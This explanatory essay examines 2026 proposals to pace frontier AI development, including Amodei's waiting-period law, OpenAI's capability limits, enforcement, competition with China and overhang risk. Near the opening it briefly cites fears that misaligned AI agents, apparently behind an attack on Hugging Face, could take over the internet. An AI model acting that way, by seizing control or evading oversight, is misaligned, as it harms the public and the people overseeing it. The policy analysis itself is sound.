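Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called on companies to slow down now. His reasons were AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. He argued that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the danger.

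His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to doing regardless of what its rivals did. Next, companies and governments in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, they would seek agreement with authoritarian governments, including China's.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier of AI. It has five parts:

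- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and the government could block their training or release.
- Evaluators would work inside each company.
- A significantly more capable model could not help to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.
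- Beyond certain levels of capability, companies could not train or deploy a model without matching gains in safety and security.

Anthropic also took steps of its own. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research to make future models more capable. This wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, it is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work, and it has paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

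A few hours later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit. Altman and Brockman argue that people should restrict how capable superintelligence becomes relative to humans. They think even a system that shared human values might slip out of control if nobody could understand it. The limits would rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

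### How much time a wait would buy

Ord's theorem implies that requiring at least 90 days for every round of improvement would rule out a mathematical singularity, but growth could still be very fast. If AI became ten times as capable in each round, the roughly four rounds allowed per year would make it 10,000 times as capable.

The wait would come on top of the time that a company needs to design, train and test the next model. The table shows how many rounds would fit into a year if no work on a round could begin until the wait was over:

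| Other work in each round | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| 5 days | 73 | 19 | 3.8 |
| 1 day | 365 | 24 | 4.0 |

A 14-day wait changes almost nothing when companies need months to develop each new model. It would matter far more if AI shortened the rest of the development process to a few days, which is when people would have the least time to react.

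Companies would continue research during the wait, using people and older models. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) includes this research in a model of AI progress. Lifland assumes that a wait of 60 to 90 days starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small. In the median result, AI fully automates AI research about two months later than it otherwise would, and nearly all office work three and a half to five months later. A 14-day wait delays these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. The figures are very uncertain, but they are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. His law would need much longer waits, or strict thresholds as well, to gain that much time.

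A waiting period would also leave gaps. It would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might improve its model in steps too small to count. Fourteen successive gains of 5 percent would nearly double a model's capability. An agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed its wait. Amodei's version of the rule restricts the use of a new model, so it would not stop a company from buying more chips or making a large improvement in one step. Anthropic's version exempts safety research, although some of that research also makes models more capable.

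Ord mentions other restrictions, including a limit on how much capability may increase each month. This would control the rate of growth directly, but a regulator would need an agreed measure of capability, while enforcing a waiting period mainly requires tracking the time elapsed and having a record of what the model was doing.

### When rivals would slow down together

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the race between AI labs to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. The values below are for one company with a single rival. The last row adds an average penalty of 1.5 for racing.

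| The company's choice | Value if the rival slows down | Value if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |
| Race, with a penalty | 2.5 | −0.5 |

Without a penalty for racing, both companies race and get 1 point each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down. If the penalty averages more than one point, each company does better by slowing down whatever its rival does, so an outcome where both slow down is stable.

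The average penalty for a violation is the size of the punishment multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If a company gains 1 point by breaking a rule, a regulator that catches half of all violations needs a punishment of more than 2 points to deter it, and one that catches a tenth needs more than 10. Harsh punishments can only partly make up for weak checking, because a company that expected to gain lasting power over everyone else might not fear any fine.

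Companies might also restrain each other without penalties if they thought racing alone was too dangerous to be worthwhile 4. Their behaviour in 2026 gives mixed evidence. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause if its models' capability far outstripped safety research, partly because an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Yet by the end of the year Anthropic had adopted its 14-day wait alone. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost". The companies evidently see some value in restraint, but they may accept short delays and still refuse a long one.

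Häggström thinks AI companies should stop development even if their rivals continue. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he calculates that if dangerous superintelligence is six generations of models away, waiting 14 days per generation would postpone it by at most 84 days. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay doing so. But if leading American companies are only a few months apart, as Amodei says, one company's departure would directly delay progress by only a few months. Häggström's position, which its supporters call "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", therefore depends heavily on whether stopping would persuade governments or other companies to act.

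### Checking compliance

Outsiders have few ways to check Anthropic's own measures. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training schedule, and that the company decides which research counts as safety work. The delay is probably real, since Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. But investors can't tell from a prospectus how Anthropic's researchers use a model during the 14 days.

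Amodei expects evaluators inside the companies to solve much of this problem, as bank supervisors do in finance. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the commitment excellent but says companies have not given evaluators full access, because they want to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that required risk reports would achieve much at a company that set out to game them. Evaluators would need the right to see records of what a model worked on, and an authority that could punish the violations they report.

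Large training runs are easier to detect than the misuse of a finished model, since they need many chips and a lot of electricity. Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power companies use for AI research. A regulator could then count chips instead of judging the purpose of each experiment, although it would still have to distinguish research from serving customers.

OpenAI's plan is harder to enforce because Altman and Brockman name no verifier, no penalty and no level for the first limit, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes. They suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the measure is hard to compare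 between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much better at research.

### The lead over China

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argues that regulation would handicap the United States because China would not accept the same constraints. The size of the handicap depends on how Chinese developers make progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites the research group Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. The top American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power, which ought to give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies appear to make up about half of that gap through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs.

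If a 16-fold advantage in computing power puts companies 13 months ahead, each doubling adds a little over three months. Halving the computing power that American companies use would then set them back about three months, which is less than their present lead. If American companies advanced more slowly, Chinese companies would also have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions on computing power or automated research would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it.

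These estimates rest on little evidence about distillation, and they describe a time when people still did most AI research. If a Chinese company automated its own research while American companies waited, it might advance much faster than the past trend suggests. On Lifland's figures, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of office work by 50 to 70 percent of a seven-month lead, if Chinese progress did not slow at all.

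A slowdown of several years would almost certainly require China's cooperation. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take that long. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He wants to keep advanced chips from China while seeking agreement on safety.

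Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If Amodei would oppose even that, competition with China is not his decisive reason for opposing a pause. He also objects to losing AI's benefits and believes that companies can build it safely.

### Benefits for the leading companies

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. Suspicion of Anthropic's motives extends beyond Washington. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing only days before it called in June for laboratories to slow or pause their work. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei's second essay, and rose by about 7 percent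 on the morning the essay appeared. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so it is unclear how much the essay contributed to the rise.

Large companies can more easily pay for auditors and lawyers and go months without a new product. But Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would not burden a start-up that builds on existing models. A delay at the frontier would also give slower rivals time to catch up, which a leading company would be unlikely to want if it aimed to keep them out. A company seeking only protection would also have little reason to propose, as Amodei does, that complying with the rules should not protect companies from lawsuits and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

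Sacks made a separate objection in August, comparing any AI regulator to the DMV, the American offices that issue driving licences. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he predicts long queues of models waiting for testing and approval. Such queues are a real risk for the parts of the plan that depend on inspectors, especially if the agency has too few. The objection doesn't apply to a fixed waiting period, which ends without approval unless the agency extends it.

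### Progress stored up during a pause

Critics of pauses also warn of an "overhang". If companies keep buying chips and improving their methods while a pause stops them from training larger models, they can make a sudden jump when it ends. For example, if the computing power used in the largest training run normally quadruples each year, companies could go straight to a run 16 times as large after a two-year pause, without anyone having studied a model of intermediate size.

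An overhang shortens the delay, but AI would still be no further ahead than it would have been without the ban. The greater problem is that AI would skip a step. Ord lists larger jumps between models among the dangers of recursive self-improvement, because society loses the chance to learn from the harm done by weaker systems. Governments could restore the missing step by raising the limit gradually, to fourfold in the first year after the ban and 16-fold in the second. They could also limit chips and research, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, so that less progress accumulated.

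UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research while its training run is postponed. Amodei accepts that this research will make up for part of the delay, though by no means all of it. Lifland's model suggests it would make up for much more. In the model, six weeks without the main training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. On either view, pausing one stage of a company's work delays the final result by less than the length of the pause.

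### Political support

Within hours of Amodei's September essay calling for a slowdown, Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the call, according to Parekh. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, opposed it. Hassabis had earlier suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement. After the Hugging Face attack, Altman had said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" while society prepared. In November he admitted that limiting superintelligence was not a natural position for him.

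Trump rejected the idea two days after the September essay. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (CBS News, 2026) quotes him saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, describes Congress as divided and considers major safety legislation or global cooperation unlikely until something goes seriously wrong.

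The administration has since taken some steps toward outside checks, but not toward a slower pace. On 29 September Trump and several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that Amodei says includes measures similar to his embedded evaluators. The United States and China have also agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.
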